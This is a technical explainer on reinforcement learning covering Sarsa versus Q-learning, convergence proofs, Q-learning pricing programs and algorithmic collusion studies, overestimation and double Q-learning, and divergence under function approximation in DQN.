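Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will behave perfectly from the next state on. An agent that still explores will not. Rummery and Niranjan (1994) tried an alternative, under the name Modified Connectionist Q-Learning, that uses the action the agent really takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was chosen at random. Sutton later called the method *Sarsa*, after the five items in each update: state, action, reward, state, action. Rummery and Niranjan used it to train neural networks that steered a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal, and found it more robust than the standard Q-learning update.

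Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory actions. Suppose the three-state task had an extra state, 0, one step before state 1, and the agent had already learned the correct values for state 1. Q-learning would value state 0 at 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.73, even when the agent then stopped by accident. Sarsa's target in that case would be 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and with ε = 0.1 its estimate would average 0.72. The gap is small here because a wrong action loses little reward. If the agent never explores, it always takes the action with the largest entry, so the two updates are identical.

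McGill University's *Lecture 10* (2026) reproduces cliff walking, an experiment from Sutton and Barto's textbook in which wrong actions are heavily penalized. The grid has four rows and twelve columns, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and both agents explore with ε = 0.1.

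Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, thirteen steps along the cliff's edge, which would return −13 if the agent never strayed from it. But one action in ten is random, and a quarter of those move the agent into the cliff, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each square along the edge and about a 22% chance over ten squares. In the plotted run, Q-learning's return settled at roughly −50 per episode. Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid and got roughly −25.

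That plot comes from a single run, but the same lecture includes a much larger comparison that Harm van Seijen and colleagues made in 2009. They averaged the first 100 episodes over 50,000 runs and added a variant, Expected Sarsa, which replaces the next action's entry with the average of all the entries, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action. Expected Sarsa did better than both other methods at every step size. Over 100,000 episodes, ordinary Sarsa came close to it only with a step size of 0.1. At large step sizes, ordinary Sarsa's values diverged and its policy deteriorated, so its advantage on this task depends on the step size.

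Van Seijen and colleagues also noticed that Q-learning's results during training got worse as its solution to the task improved. It began with detours that kept away from the cliff, then refined them into a path along the edge.

"Optimal" in Q-learning describes the policy in the finished table, followed without random actions. If exploration stops, the Q-learning agent walks along the edge and never falls, while Sarsa's detour wastes steps. If exploration fades gradually, Sarsa also ends up on the edge. Q-learning's policy is more useful for training in a simulator, where falls do no real damage. A physical robot that keeps exploring will actually fall, and only Sarsa's values account for those falls.

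The best action can even depend on how much the agent explores. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with three states and two actions at γ = 0.9. Without exploration, one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. When half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the first falls to 58.6 and the second to 58.8, because the first leads towards a state where a random choice can reduce its reward. To choose the best action, an agent therefore has to take into account how it will behave later. The same difference between the two updates became important again in 2016, when researchers studied agents that people interrupt.

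Q-learning accounts for danger that comes from the environment and leaves out only the danger from the agent's own random actions. If the ground were slippery, so that one step in forty went over the edge whatever the agent chose, those falls would be part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to stay away from the edge.

Sarsa has no measure of safety separate from reward. It learns to avoid the edge only because it falls off during learning and receives a large negative reward. If a fall gave a reward of −1, like any other step, and ended the episode, Sarsa and Q-learning would both learn to jump off immediately, because that would return −1, while the shortest path to the goal returns −13.

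## Proofs that Q-learning converges, from 1992

Watkins's thesis included a sketch of a proof that the table of Q-values ends up correct. In *Reinforcement Learning*, he recalls that Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, contacted him to point out that the sketch did not show convergence *with probability one*. Weaker kinds of convergence, such as Sutton's 1988 result for TD(0), describe an average over many imagined runs, so any single run could still keep straying from the correct values. Convergence with probability one means that there is zero probability of a run in which some entry fails to settle on its correct value. The difference matters because an agent usually gets only one run. Watkins and Dayan published a full proof in 1992.

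### The theorem

The theorem of Watkins and Dayan concerns a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. The agent keeps its Q-values in a table. Suppose that:

1. no reward is larger in size than some fixed bound;
2. the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
3. the step sizes are at least 0 and below 1, and for each entry the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃, … on successive tries satisfy

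   Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

Then, with probability one, Q(s, a) converges to Q\*(s, a) for every state and action.

The bound on rewards is mostly a convenience, and later proofs relaxed it. The second condition is much stricter. A fisher who tries the market only three times has a 1 in 125 chance of finding no buyer each time, and would then give up on the market. More tries make this less likely, but no finite number rules it out. Watkins and Dayan admit that the condition is strong, but argue that no method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random. Trying everything can also be slow, and dangerous if some actions do damage.

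The first sum in the third condition ensures that an entry can move as far as it needs to. Suppose an entry starts at 0, every target is 1, and the step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1. The entry never gets past about 0.71. The second sum controls noise. With a constant step size of 0.1, an entry fluctuates forever, with a standard deviation about 23% as large as a single target's. A step size of 1/(n+1) on the nth try satisfies both requirements and makes the entry the plain average of its starting value and all its targets so far.

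The proof also depends on storing the Q-values in a table, because each experience then changes only one entry. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may converge to wrong values, or not converge, when the Q-values are stored in other ways.

### A game played with old experiences

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game called the *action-replay process*. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one of the agent's experiences. The cards form a stack in chronological order, with the newest on top and a card containing the table's starting values at the bottom.

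A player in state s who chooses action a discards cards from the top of the deck until one matches both s and a. The player then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on that card. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to the card's next state, keeping only the cards underneath. On tails, the player discards this card too and continues searching. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value for s and a, and the game ends. Every game ends because the deck only shrinks.

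The first half of the proof shows that the table's entries are exactly the best values in this game. More precisely, the most a player can expect from choosing a in state s, with n cards in the deck, equals the learning agent's Q(s, a) after n experiences. With no experience cards this is true by construction. Now suppose it is true for n−1 cards, and put the nth on top. For any other state and action, the player discards the new card immediately and nothing changes, just as Q-learning leaves all the other entries alone. For the state and action on the card, the player has a probability α of receiving r and moving to s′ with n−1 cards left, where the best choice is worth max Q(s′, a′). Otherwise the player continues as if the card had never been there, and can expect the old Q(s, a). The expected total is

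(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

which is Q-learning's update with its terms rearranged.

We can check this with the three-state walk from the previous section. After two complete walks with a step size of 0.5, the entry for walking on from state 2 was 0.225, which the table rounded to 0.23. The deck then has six cards. A player in state 2 first meets the card from the second walk. Heads leads to state 3 with four cards left, one of which records the first walk's final step and its reward of 1. If the next toss is also heads, the player collects that reward. The probability of two heads is 1/4, and one step of discounting multiplies the reward by 0.9, so this route is worth 0.225. If the first toss is tails, the player can still reach state 3 through the first walk's card, but no card for state 3 lies beneath it, so that route is worth nothing.

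The second half of the proof shows that the game comes to resemble the real world. With step sizes of 1/(n+1), the coin tosses give every matching card the same chance of being chosen. The game's market therefore lacks a buyer about as often as the real one did in the fisher's experience, and this proportion approaches one day in five. With a constant step size of 0.5, the newest card is chosen half the time, so a single day without a buyer would raise the game's chance of finding no buyer to at least 50%, and its probabilities would never converge. The condition on the squares of the step sizes rules out constant step sizes.

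The remaining difficulty is that play moves down the deck towards old cards, where the game is still a poor copy of the world. Discounting limits the harm. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, everything after the fiftieth action is worth at most about 0.05, so the player needs to stay among the later cards only for some fixed number of actions. To fall below a given level in one action, the player must toss tails on every matching card above it, which has a probability of at most e to the power −Σα. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, a tall enough deck makes this arbitrarily unlikely. The player therefore almost certainly meets rewards and probabilities close to the real ones during those actions, so the game's best values, which are the entries in the table, must approach Q\*.

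Regehr and Ayoub (2021) rewrote the argument for students in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*. Their proof relies on only one outside result, a classic theorem about averaging noisy samples.

An agent that learns repeatedly from old records is in effect putting used cards back into the deck. Watkins and Dayan point out that if a Q-learning agent does this endlessly, its table becomes optimal for the sample of the world in its records. Similarly, TD(0) in the eight-episode example settled on the values of the most likely model.

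### Shrinking the largest error

Jaakkola and colleagues objected that the card-game proof applies only to Q-learning and obscures the algorithm's connection to the general theory of *stochastic approximation*, the study of repeated noisy corrections. They gave a second proof in 1993. Tsitsiklis (1994) independently developed a similar proof in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*. Both proofs start from value iteration, the noiseless case, and then add noise.

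Write TQ for the table that results from putting Q into the right-hand side of Bellman's equation:

TQ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Take any two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let d be the largest difference between matching entries. In any state, the largest entry in one table's row can differ from the largest entry in the other's by at most d. Apply T to both tables and subtract. The rewards cancel, which leaves

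|TQ₁(s, a) − TQ₂(s, a)| ≤ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) |max Q₁(s′, a′) − max Q₂(s′, a′)| ≤ γd

The last step holds because an average of numbers no larger than d is no larger than d. If Q₂ is Q\*, which T leaves unchanged, it follows that applying T to any table multiplies its largest error by at most γ. Mathematicians call such an operation a *contraction*.

Each of Q-learning's targets is an unbiased sample of TQ(s, a), so the update is

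Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ TQ(s, a) − Q(s, a) + w ]

where w is noise that averages zero. Suppose that from some moment on, no entry is wrong by more than D. The average target is then wrong by at most γD. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, every entry eventually moves most of the way to its targets, and because their squares have a finite sum, the noise averages out. At γ = 0.9, a time must come after which no entry is wrong by more than, say, 0.91D. The same argument then starts again from 0.91D, and after 25 rounds the largest error is below a tenth of D. The proof puts no limit on how long a round may last.

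The classical theorems assume that each expected update reduces a smooth measure of total error, such as the sum of the squared errors, but updates based on Bellman's equation don't always do so. If ten states all lead to an eleventh, whose value is wrong by 1 while every other value is correct, one sweep at γ = 0.9 may correct the eleventh but leave the other ten wrong by 0.9 each. The largest error has then fallen from 1 to 0.9, but the sum of squares has risen from 1 to 8.1. Both groups therefore had to extend the theory to cover updates that reduce the largest error.

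Tsitsiklis thought the 1992 proof was very clever, but he found a hidden assumption in it. The proof treats the step sizes for each table entry as fixed in advance. Because an entry's step size is zero whenever the agent is doing something else, this also fixes the agent's choices in advance. The proof therefore excludes agents that consult their tables before acting, as nearly all practical agents do. Tsitsiklis's version covers these agents, provided that they choose each action before seeing its result.

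Tsitsiklis also allowed unbounded rewards with finite variance, and parallel computers that work from out-of-date copies of the table. Watkins and Dayan had covered undiscounted tasks only if every policy eventually reaches an end. He extended this to tasks such as finding the shortest route on a map, where a policy can go round in circles forever, as long as every circle adds to the distance travelled.

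### Sarsa's extra condition

The Q-learning theorem guarantees that the values in the table converge, even if the agent behaves badly forever. Sarsa's values depend on the agent's behavior because its targets use the action the agent actually takes next. Singh and colleagues proved in 2000 that Sarsa's values converge to Q\* if, besides the usual conditions, exploration declines toward zero but never stops. They called such a policy "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration".

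They give ε = c/n as an example, where n counts the agent's visits to the current state and c is between 0 and 1. At c = 0.5, the agent makes only about seven random choices in its first million visits to a state. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the random choices never stop. With ε = 0.5/n², the expected total number of random choices would be less than one, and the agent might never discover that an untried action was better.

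The proof for Sarsa reuses the contraction. Sarsa's target is Q-learning's target minus the gap between the best entry in the next state's row and the entry for the action taken there. As exploration fades, the average gap goes to zero and the contraction still shrinks the errors. The same exploration schedule also strengthens the guarantee for Q-learning, because the agent's behaviour becomes optimal along with its table.

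Singh and colleagues proved that when exploration continues at a fixed rate, as in ordinary ε-greedy, Sarsa finds the best policy available to an agent that must keep exploring that way. They found this result somewhat self-contradictory, because the agent explores forever but its step sizes shrink towards zero, so it gradually loses the ability to learn from what it finds.

### A proof checked by computer

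Convergence proofs are easy to get wrong. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) lists errors that had passed review. According to an erratum, one of the main results of a 2012 paper on actor-critic methods is entirely wrong. In 2021 another group pointed out that an earlier published proof about average rewards was not actually a proof. The second edition of a well-known textbook fixes a major gap in the first. These errors concern related algorithms and methods, not the 1992 theorem, but Zhang argues that even sound papers omit details about the probabilities of infinitely long runs.

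Zhang therefore proved the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, along with that of a version of TD learning that computes values from features. The step size in the Q-learning theorem is

α = 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1

Here t counts all the agent's steps so far. Many earlier proofs used a separate count for each entry, which makes the mathematics easier but is rarely done in practice. With a shared count, a rarely visited entry misses many of the large early step sizes, so a proof must show that the ones it does receive still have an infinite sum. The lower limit of 2/3 is an artifact of Zhang's method of proof.

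The most troublesome part was proving a formula for the expected update given everything that has happened so far, which most readers would accept at a glance. The proof took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. Zhang started without knowing Lean and finished in three months of part-time work, using language models to learn it, search for existing results and prove small lemmas.

The checked theorem is narrower than Tsitsiklis's because it assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy, so the agent never acts on what it learns. Under that policy, the agent must be able to get from any state and action to any other, and must not fall into a regular cycle. Zhang leaves Sarsa, and Q-learning with a changing policy, to future work and expects them to need major additions.

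### Hidden states, changing worlds and other learners

All these proofs assume that the agent can observe the state and that the rewards and probabilities stay the same. If fish rot on the road and the fisher's table does not record their age, a single entry covers both fresh and rotten fish. Its value depends on how often the fisher dawdles and may be wrong for both.

The theorem requires step sizes that shrink toward zero, which makes Q-learning slow to adapt if the world changes. Suppose a sale has always paid 1, and after 1,000 sales the price drops permanently to 0. With step sizes of 1/(n+1), the entry is still about 0.5 after another 1,000 sales. A constant step size of 0.1 would bring it below 0.01 within 44 sales, but a noisy entry never settles with that step size.

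Another learning agent also makes the environment change, because each agent's rewards depend on what the other does, and the other keeps revising its policy. No general theorem guarantees that two Q-learning agents will converge, or that they will have learned good policies if they do.

### Pricing programs

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices against each other. In their main experiment, two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that would maximize the firms' joint profit was about 1.9. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. Each program's reward was its own firm's profit, and the discount factor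 γ was 0.95. Exploration began at 100% and declined over time. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session when neither program's preferred action in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point. They measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the level of a perfect cartel.

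| Setting | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, large random shifts in demand | 70% |
| Two firms, γ = 0.35 | 16% |

The result held across 10,000 combinations of step size and exploration rate, with the two-firm average staying between 70% and 90%.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, which economists usually define by a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues tested for such a scheme by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had ended. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices then rose back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Prices were also close to competitive when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not punish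 undercutting.

Besides having two learners, the experiment departs from the 1992 theorem in its exploration and step size. Exploration faded over time, so each table entry got only about 20 random tries in total, where the theorem needs infinitely many, and the step size stayed at 0.15. Critics focused on exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarizes a 2023 objection by Abada and Lambin, who attributed the high prices to imperfect exploration rather than sophistication in the programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes later work by Abada and colleagues that found no collusion once ε-greedy exploration was large enough. Lambin has also argued that the apparent punishments are spurious and that simultaneous learning produces the high prices.

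Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accepted in their reply, *Algorithmic collusion*, that such programs sometimes reach high prices even where the design makes collusion impossible. They maintained that genuine collusion also occurs, and that how often and in what way the programs explore help determine which of the two happens.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports the most damaging test so far. It reproduced the original market and its high prices, and confirmed that a one-period price cut is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a one-period cut isn't the best way to cheat. When the researchers held one program's strategy fixed and calculated the best response to it, that response raised profit by 17.5% on average. This suggests the high prices last because neither program ever tries the profitable deviation.

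That figure is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which also calculated best responses to a rival whose strategy was held fixed and found that the programs fell short of them by only 0.2% on average. If the 0.2% is the loss from a single choice, repeated losses at γ = 0.95 could add up to about 4%, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained. The high prices are well established, but the punishment explanation now looks doubtful.

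The right remedy depends on what causes the collusion. A regulator who thinks the cause is learned threats might try to separate programs that have learned together. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, profit gains fell from 85% to about 20%, but most of the gain returned in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) suggests adding random noise to the times when programs change their prices, because collusion was stronger when a program could react to its rival's latest change.

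It is also unclear how far these results apply to real markets. At a typical setting, learning took 850,000 periods, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) weakens this objection, because more advanced algorithms learned collusive prices much faster in some runs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning for pricing. The field evidence concerns pricing software in general. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German towns with two competing petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations adopted such software, but not when only one did.

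## Function approximation: overestimated and diverging values, from 1993

The proofs that Q-learning converges rely on a table of values, and most tasks are far too large for one. Even if a computer could store an entry for every position in backgammon, an agent would never visit most of them. *Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. The simplest kind is linear. Each state has a list of features, such as the piece counts in Samuel's checkers program, and its value is a weighted sum of them:

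V(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

After each step, every weight moves in proportion to the TD error δ and to its own feature:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α δ xᵢ(s)

A neural network uses a more flexible formula, and each of its weights moves in proportion to how strongly it affects the state's value.

Sharing parameters lets an agent apply what it learns in one state to similar states it has never seen. A fisher who finds that rain keeps buyers away from one market can expect the same at another. But an update for one state also changes the values of other states, whether or not they should change. By 1993, several researchers had seen Q-learning fail with neural networks, sometimes even when the network could have represented good values.

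### The maximum of noisy estimates

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many of these failures to the maximum in Q-learning's target. Approximated values are nearly always a little wrong. Even if the errors average zero for every action, the largest estimate tends to have a positive error.

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Q-learning uses the largest of the ten estimates as the value of the state. That largest estimate averages 1.54, even though the estimate for each action is correct on average.

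Thrun and Schwartz worked out the case where the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the maximum is too high by an average of

ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The bias is a third of ε for two actions and 0.82ε for ten. It disappears if one action is better than the rest by a margin too large for the errors to reverse. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected less trouble in games, which often have only a few good moves, than in navigation, where several directions may be about equally good.

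Bootstrapping makes the bias larger, because each inflated value becomes part of the target for earlier states. Suppose every state has ten actions, none of which ever earns a reward, and the noise never averages out. If the estimates average m, their targets average γ(m + 1.54), so m settles at about 14 when γ = 0.9 and about 152 when γ = 0.99, although the true values are all zero.

If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose correctly, because it only compares values. But the errors differ, and the agent prefers the actions whose values it most overestimates. Suppose it knows that one action is worth 0, and ten others are worth −1 but have estimates with the same noise as before. In 82% of cases, at least one of the ten will have an estimate above 0, so the agent will choose a bad action and predict a positive return. This is a serious problem if a learned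 value is used as a safety check, because the agent chooses an action for its high estimate, which makes that estimate more likely to be too high than one picked at random.

High starting values encourage an agent to explore actions it has not tried, and they fade as it tries them. Overestimation, by contrast, arises during learning, so the agent can overestimate an action even after updating its value many times.

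The longer a reward is delayed, the less error Q-learning can tolerate. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, then at γ = 0.98 the correct value 59 steps from the goal is about 0.006 higher than the value 60 steps away. Lowering γ shrinks both values towards zero, and raising it makes them nearly equal. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that with five actions and a path of 60 steps, Q-learning should be expected to fail at every γ if ε is above 0.0094, which is less than 1% of the reward.

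That calculation describes a worst case, in which all the actions in the next state are equally good, but Thrun and Schwartz's experimental results were consistent with it. They tried six kinds of function approximator on a simulated robot that had to get past an obstacle to a goal. Even with the best one, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. With one of the weaker ones, values were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

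### Double Q-learning

Random rewards cause the same bias in a table. This doesn't contradict the 1992 theorem, because a table's noise eventually averages out, but Q-learning can perform badly for a long time before it does. In 2010 van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two tables and tossing a coin at each step to decide which one to update. If the coin picks the first, the update is

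Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q₂(s′, a\*) − Q₁(s, a) ]

where a\* is the action with the largest entry in Q₁'s row for s′. The first table chooses the action and the second supplies its value. When the coin picks the second table, they swap roles.

In the ten-action example, Q₁ still overestimates the action it picks by 1.54 on average. But Q₂ was trained on different experiences, so its error for that action averages zero, and the target is correct on average.

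The method can underestimate values when the actions are not equally good. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same noise as before. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20. With two tables, Q₁ ranks the worse action higher 24% of the time, so Q₂'s value for the chosen action averages 0.76, below the true maximum of 1. Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning nevertheless converges to the optimal policy when the values are stored in a table.

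### A weight that grows without limit

Overestimation requires taking a maximum over noisy estimates, but shared parameters can make values grow without limit even without noise or a choice of action. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised an example with two states and a single weight w. The states have features 1 and 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, and there is never any reward, so the correct weight is 0.

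Suppose the agent updates only the first state. The TD error is 0 + γ(2w) − w, and the update is

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 2,200 times its starting value. Each update moves the first state's value towards its target, but the shared weight raises the second state's value by twice as much, so the target rises by more than the first state's value does. In a table, the update would have left the second state's value unchanged. The growth happens at any γ above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows it.

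Updating the second state can stop this growth. If that state leads back to itself 19 times in 20 and otherwise ends the episode, each update there lowers w by 5.8% on average. An ordinary episode contains about twenty of these updates for every update to the first state, so w shrinks to 0. If the agent instead updates the two states equally often, w still grows by about 1.7% per pair of updates.

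An on-policy learner updates each state as often as its policy visits it. An off-policy learner might estimate the value of a policy that stays in the second state while itself following one that leaves immediately. It would then use the second state's value often but rarely correct it.

Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995, with seven states, eight weights and again no reward. The agent visits all seven states equally often but learns the value of a policy that always goes to the seventh. Each of the first six states has its own weight wᵢ and the value 2wᵢ + w₈, and the seventh has the value w₇ + 2w₈. In the usual textbook version, γ is 0.99, w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights start at 1, so the first six values are 3 and the seventh is 12. The first six states each have a TD error of 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88, and the seventh has an error of −0.12. One update of every state therefore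 raises w₈ by 53.3α and lowers it by only 0.24α. Because the seventh state's value includes 2w₈, the target rises too, and the weights diverge. A lack of capacity isn't the cause, since Baird's formula has more weights than there are states and could represent the correct values exactly.

### What on-policy learning guarantees

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that linear TD(λ) converges with probability one if it updates states in the order that the policy visits them. The theorem covers a fixed policy on a task that never ends, and it requires linearly independent features and step sizes that shrink in the usual way.

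Their proof splits the average update into two steps. The first applies Bellman's equation to get a new list of values, and the second, *projection*, finds the closest list that the features can express. Closeness means squared error, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. By this measure, the Bellman step multiplies the difference between any two lists by at most γ, and projection never increases it, so the two steps together are a contraction.

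With any other weighting, projection may increase differences by more than the Bellman operation reduces them. The two-state example counts only the first state's error. At γ = 0.9, the first state's target is 1.8w, so the closest fit changes w to 1.8w, and the second state's value changes from 2w to 3.6w.

Convergence doesn't mean that the values are correct, because the features may be unable to express the correct ones. In a shorter paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the two researchers give a bound on the final error:

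error of TD(λ) ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest error the features allow

At γ = 0.9, the factor is 10 for λ = 0, 5.5 for λ = 0.5 and 1 for λ = 1. At γ = 0.99, the error of TD(0) could be a hundred times that of the best available fit. If the features can express the correct values exactly, TD finds them at every λ.

The same paper reports two results that limit the theorem. First, for any way of sampling states that differs from the policy's own, there is some task on which linear TD(0) diverges. Second, the paper gives a nonlinear formula whose values diverge even on-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called that formula contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could also diverge.

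The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that changes as the agent learns. Gordon later proved a weaker result for this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*. With one-step Sarsa or the kind of update TD-Gammon used, the weights may oscillate forever but stay within a bounded region.

Sutton and Barto named the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*. Q-learning with a neural network combines all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of divergence, because a table keeps the states' values separate, Monte Carlo targets don't move when the weights change, and on-policy learning updates each state often enough.

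### Deep Q-networks

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), most researchers kept to linear approximators for some time after these results because the guarantees were better. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind then combined all three parts of the triad in the *deep Q-network* (DQN), published in 2013 and extended in 2015. It learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen and the score.

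Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) describe the set-up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. A network with about 1.5 million parameters takes in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale, and outputs one value for each action. Rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.99. Training on one game takes 200 million frames, or about a week on one GPU, and the settings are the same for every game.

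DQN depended on two additions to Q-learning. With *experience replay*, the agent stores its last million transitions and learns from random batches of 32. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so learning from them in order would bias the network towards whatever was on the screen. Random batches mix old and new situations. The *target network* is a copy of the network, and this copy supplies the values in the targets. The program copies the current weights into it every 10,000 steps and keeps it fixed in between, so the targets don't shift each time the main network changes.

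Neither addition removes the triad. Replay makes learning more off-policy, because the stored transitions come from a mixture of old policies. In the two-state example, a target network would only slow the divergence. Between copies, w moves towards 1.8 times its value at the last copy, and the next copy sets the target to 1.8 times the new value.

DQN still worked well. Its median score over 49 games was 93.5%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. It scored over 1,300% on Breakout and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where random play also scores no points.

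Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's predictions with the returns its policy went on to get, and found that it also overestimated them in all 49 games, sometimes enormously. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell just as the overestimates began to grow. Their remedy, Double DQN, changes only the learning target. The current network picks the best next action, and the target network supplies that action's value.

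| Test on 49 games | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starts, up to 5 minutes: median | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Usual starts, up to 5 minutes: mean | 241% | 330% |
| Starts taken from human play, up to 30 minutes: median | 47.5% | 88.4% |
| Starts taken from human play, up to 30 minutes: mean | 122% | 273% |

The comparison is strict because Double DQN used settings that Mnih and colleagues had tuned for DQN. Double DQN didn't help in every game. The score rose from 70% to 180% in Asterix but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede, and DQN already played Pong perfectly despite slightly overestimating values.

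A target network is a recent copy of the network whose values it is used to check, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to the 2010 design and trained two sets of values on different batches, each supplying targets for the other. Their method overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it on 47 of 57 games.

### How often values diverge in practice

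DQN's success left it unclear whether the deadly triad was a danger in practice or only in contrived examples. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so they counted a run as "soft divergence" if any estimate did.

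| Method | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|
| Q-learning without a target network, all settings | 61% |
| The same, one-step targets only | 94% |
| The same, ten-step targets only | 21% |
| Two networks, with the current one supplying the value | 33% |
| Two networks, with the target network supplying the value (as in Double DQN) | about 10% |

No run diverged without limit, but values often rose past a million before falling back below 100. The two-state example shows the same pattern if its values are changed to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u) and the agent can adjust both w and u. The values grow at first and then settle at the correct value of 0, so extra parameters can let the learner correct values that have grown too large.

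The researchers had therefore expected larger networks to be more stable, but with plain Q-learning the largest networks produced impossible values in 67% of runs, compared with 53% for the smallest. The larger networks still played better. Replaying transitions with large errors more often, which takes the learning further off-policy, raised the share of double Q-learning runs with impossible values from 2% to 23%.

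Runs with impossible values generally scored worse, but this is a correlation, and a few runs with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the values kept the actions in roughly the right order. Each run was also only a tenth as long as DQN's original training. Even so, an estimate of a million where the limit is 100 is useless for predicting how much reward an agent's behaviour will bring, and a network can produce one without the program visibly failing.

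### When the update is stable

Tabular methods converge because each update is a contraction, so several researchers have looked for conditions under which updates to shared parameters are also contractions. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) approximated a deep network's update by a linear one and asked when that update shrinks the largest error. They used the answer to build an algorithm that learned simulated movement tasks stably without a target network or a second set of values. Its performance was close to or better than that of the best methods of the time.

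Linear function approximation allows a more exact condition for convergence. Q-learning is still hard to analyse in this case because its maximum can select a different action whenever the weights change. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) treats this as switching between matrices. Each policy has a matrix, and each learning step multiplies the current error in the weights by one of these matrices or a blend of them. The *joint spectral radius* is the fastest long-run rate of growth that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If it is below 1, the average update has exactly one solution and the error shrinks towards zero exponentially.

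The two-state example has only one policy, so it has only one matrix, which is a single number. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, with updates divided equally between the states, that number is about 1.01, so the example fails the test.

Some failures can be fixed with a smaller step size. Lee and Lim describe a single state, with a feature of 10, that leads back to itself with no reward, using γ = 0.9. At a step size of α = 0.5, each update multiplies the weight w by −4, so w alternates in sign and keeps growing in size. Any positive α below 0.2 would fix this, but no positive step size fixes the two-state example.

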